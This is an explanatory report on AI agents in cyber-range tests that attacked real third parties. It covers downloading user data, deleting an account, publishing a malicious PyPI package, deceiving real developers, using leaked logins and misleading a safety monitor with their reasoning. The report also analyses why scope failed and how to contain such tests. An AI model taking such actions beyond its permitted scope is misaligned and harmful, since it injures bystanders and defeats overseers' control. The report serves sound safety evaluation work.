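Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target before it searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company. It then downloaded user data from a real company with a matching name and deleted an account. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check that a fictional name doesn't match a real company or website, but missed this match because the domain was little known. Models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the domain.

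Mythos 5 published the package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. Mythos 5 had not picked these first victims and, as in other untargeted attacks, learned afterwards whom it had hit. It made a more deliberate choice when one scanner leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database.

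Anthropic reported in July that the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it compromised one company's application. According to a correction in September, it tried to access several neighbouring systems, rather than every target it scanned, and got into one. The model was searching widely for a machine that might hold the flag, and the one it entered had basic weaknesses.

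In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, the newest of the three, had stopped. Later experiments suggested that this was luck. When researchers restarted the run from the point where the model had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would need about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped, and if its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

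The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another misconfiguration. Its persistence is therefore poor evidence about whether it could judge when to give up.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't show how often agents attack outside systems when they have the opportunity, because in many of the other runs the agent may never have found an internet connection or lost its assigned target. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since done an initial scan of its own records and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its tests. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* links to a similar case at Meta.

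### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges between 25 and 28 July. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

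Most of the 19 actions were not separate choices of a victim. AISI traced them primarily to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describe the main activities in AISI's technical report, which differ in what the agents were aiming at:

| Activity | Aimed at | New target? |
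|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and tried to deceive its developers | Two real developers with no connection to the range | Yes |
| Its code ran briefly in an isolated environment belonging to another person, where it looked for login details | Whoever ran the code | Not chosen in advance, because that person decided to test the code |
| In another run, Mythos 5 created 145 code repositories, and some of their contents ran in GitHub's automated update service | Apparently any automated system that would process them | Unclear |
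| Agents in separate runs shared accounts and left each other messages | Nobody | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol put an attack server on the public internet | The range's own target machine | No |

The clearest case of an agent choosing new victims occurred in one run. The agent could not find a way into the range's target, so it searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for names from the fictional scenario and found a project whose name contained one. Activity on that project led it to a second developer, whose email address used a domain that also appeared in the range's network records, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent concluded that both developers were part of the exercise and that infecting their projects would give it control of the target. A human maintainer rejected the agent's code.

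These matches were much weaker evidence than the agent took them to be. If one unrelated project in 100,000 contained a keyword by coincidence, about 1,000 out of 100 million projects would match. Even if one project belonged to the exercise, a match picked at random would have only about a 0.1% chance of being the right one. A second coincidence adds little evidence if the agent finds it by searching among everyone connected with the first match.

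### Mistake, recklessness or unclear scope

Anthropic at first attributed its incidents mainly to a mistake by the models, which had been told there was no internet and so thought the real systems they reached were part of the simulation. The company called this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend.

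Anthropic revised that view in September. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results the agent had received during its run, without the context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly described evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, covering only the period when it was debating whether the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the models could recognise the evidence but interpreted it in ways that let them continue.

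Mythos 5 might not have stopped even if it had better recognized that its targets were real. The researchers replayed the run from just before the agent committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the systems were real. The agent then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. This is fairly strong evidence of recklessness, although the agent was continuing a plan it had already started and might behave differently from a fresh start.

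Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had permission to include it. In replays, it engaged with the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was read-only. A direct message from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Unclear scope explains much more of this agent's behaviour than a failure to recognise a real company.

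The scope was also partly unclear in AISI's tests. Chaos Labs reports that the prompt identified which networks the agents could attack, but didn't explain how they could use the internet or forbid them to deceive people. In several runs, a mix-up between the two ranges' prompts marked the intended entry point as out of bounds, so an agent that followed its instructions could not succeed. The mix-up can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs with the correct instructions.

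Anthropic later built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour. The models also took these actions only when they had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Even so, stating the scope clearly doesn't seem to be enough to keep every model within it.

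If an agent attacks the wrong company because it can't tell who owns a system, its reconnaissance is poor, and improving it would make the agent better at intrusion and less likely to hit bystanders. If the agent is simply reckless, better reconnaissance would only help it reach more systems. If nobody told the agent where to stop, evaluators can learn little from the incident about whether it would obey a clear limit.

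### Choosing well and staying in scope

An agent chooses targets well if it picks the systems most likely to advance its goal, whether or not they are in scope. Its skill at choosing targets therefore doesn't show whether it follows the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, directed its attack at the assigned machine but used outside services that AISI had not approved.

The agents that turned to new organisations chose badly given their assigned goal, because none of those organisations held the flag. The agents picked them based on a similar name, a neighbouring address or a shared keyword. An intruder seeking a particular victim would waste a lot of effort using an agent that picked targets this way.

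The same agents did find real systems they could break into, which is most of what an untargeted attacker needs, though this is weak evidence of skill. Irregular says that the real company with the matching name lacked several common protections and that most leading models could easily exploit it. Irregular has an interest in playing down the incident, but Anthropic also describes the techniques in its first three incidents as basic.

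Mythos 5's package is harder to classify. Anthropic considers it plausible that the exercise's designers intended something like this as a solution. If so, the agent correctly worked out how to reach its target, and the mistake was publishing the package on a public registry, where strangers would install it.

An agent's good record of staying within scope also provides little protection against deliberate misuse, because a criminal using the agent would choose the targets and the agent would attack them.

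### Containing a test in which agents find their own targets

Keeping an agent within the exercise is harder when it is supposed to find its own targets, because a complete list of permitted machines would reveal much of what it is meant to discover. If the description is vague, the agent must decide which machines belong to the exercise, and the agents in these incidents decided wrongly.

Using network controls to keep the agent inside the range solves much of this problem. If the agent can reach only machines in the range, it can explore freely without being told in advance which ones exist. Opus 4.7's assumption that anything it could reach was part of the exercise would then be correct, though making the same assumption in other work would still be dangerous.

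A prompt alone can't keep an agent within scope, partly because its effect fades. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start would have been thousands of lines back. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given their open internet access and missing filters.

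Network isolation alone can't keep agents from attacking systems outside the exercise. Irregular's environment was supposed to be closed, and when that failed, the prompt made matters worse by stating that there was no internet access. An accurate prompt would state which systems the agent may attack, that it must leave others alone even if it can reach them, and what to do if its target disappears. Allowing the agent to end a broken task also helps. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could do so without penalty, the model ended the task in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

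Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a test without public sources leaves out part of reconnaissance. Instead of open internet access, evaluators could supply saved copies of web pages and a private store of software. Restricting agents to a few well-known sites would not have prevented the worst incidents, since Mythos 5 caused harm through PyPI and targeted people through GitHub, both of which programmers use every day. These substitutes also need protection. According to Chaos Labs, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through the system that supplied their test with software.

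Monitoring can catch what gets through, but it shouldn't depend on the agent's own explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions without the agent's reasoning, but only about 1% when given that reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. A rule that blocks connections to outside addresses doesn't depend on such judgements.

AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run, and will check that the intended solution works. Irregular plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the test is built. Evaluators who block outside connections should still record every attempted connection and score these attempts separately from the agent's choices inside the range. Otherwise, an agent that gives up when its target disappears would get the same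 score as one that spends the next ten hours trying to reach somebody else's network.
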